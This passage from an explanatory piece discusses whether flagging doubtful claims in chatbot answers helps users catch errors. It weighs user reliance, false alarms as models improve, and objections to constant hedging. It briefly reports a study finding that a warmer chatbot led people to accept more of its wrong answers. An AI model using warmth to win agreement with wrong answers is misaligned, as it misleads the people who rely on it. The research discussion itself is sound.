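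In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people continued to rely on a chatbot even though they had fact-checking tools. Some always checked its answers and others never did, depending largely on the users' own characteristics. A warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

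This limits how much even a good flag can help. In the opening example, a reader who checks all 30 flagged claims finds 15 of the 20 errors, and one who checks half of them finds seven or eight. A reader who checks none finds no errors, though the warning may still make that reader less willing to act on a doubtful claim.

### Do frequent warnings lose their effect?

A common objection to flags is that people stop noticing warnings they see often. None of the experiments above tested this directly, because none compared rare warnings with frequent ones. There is related evidence that people check less carefully as their work grows. In one study, people evaluating AI answers relied more on surface cues as their tasks became denser, and they accepted well-formed but wrong answers as credible.

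Ignoring frequent warnings can also be a reasonable response to false alarms, which become more common as models improve. In the opening example, the warnings on the weakest claims marked 15 of the 20 false claims but also 15 of the 80 true ones. Suppose a better model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 claims, and its warnings separate true from false equally well. They would again mark 15 false claims, but also about 184 true ones. Only one warning in 13 would mark an error, compared with one in two before.

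Flagged claims would still be about 12 times as likely to be false as unflagged ones. But a reader who checked ten flagged claims would quite possibly find nothing wrong and might stop checking. A developer could flag only the most doubtful claims, which would make each warning more credible but leave more errors unmarked.

Yona, Geva and Matias consider a related objection, that users prefer decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. They reply that a model can flag just the specific date or line of code that is in doubt and answer the rest directly. This would also limit how many warnings readers see, provided the model can tell which details are doubtful.
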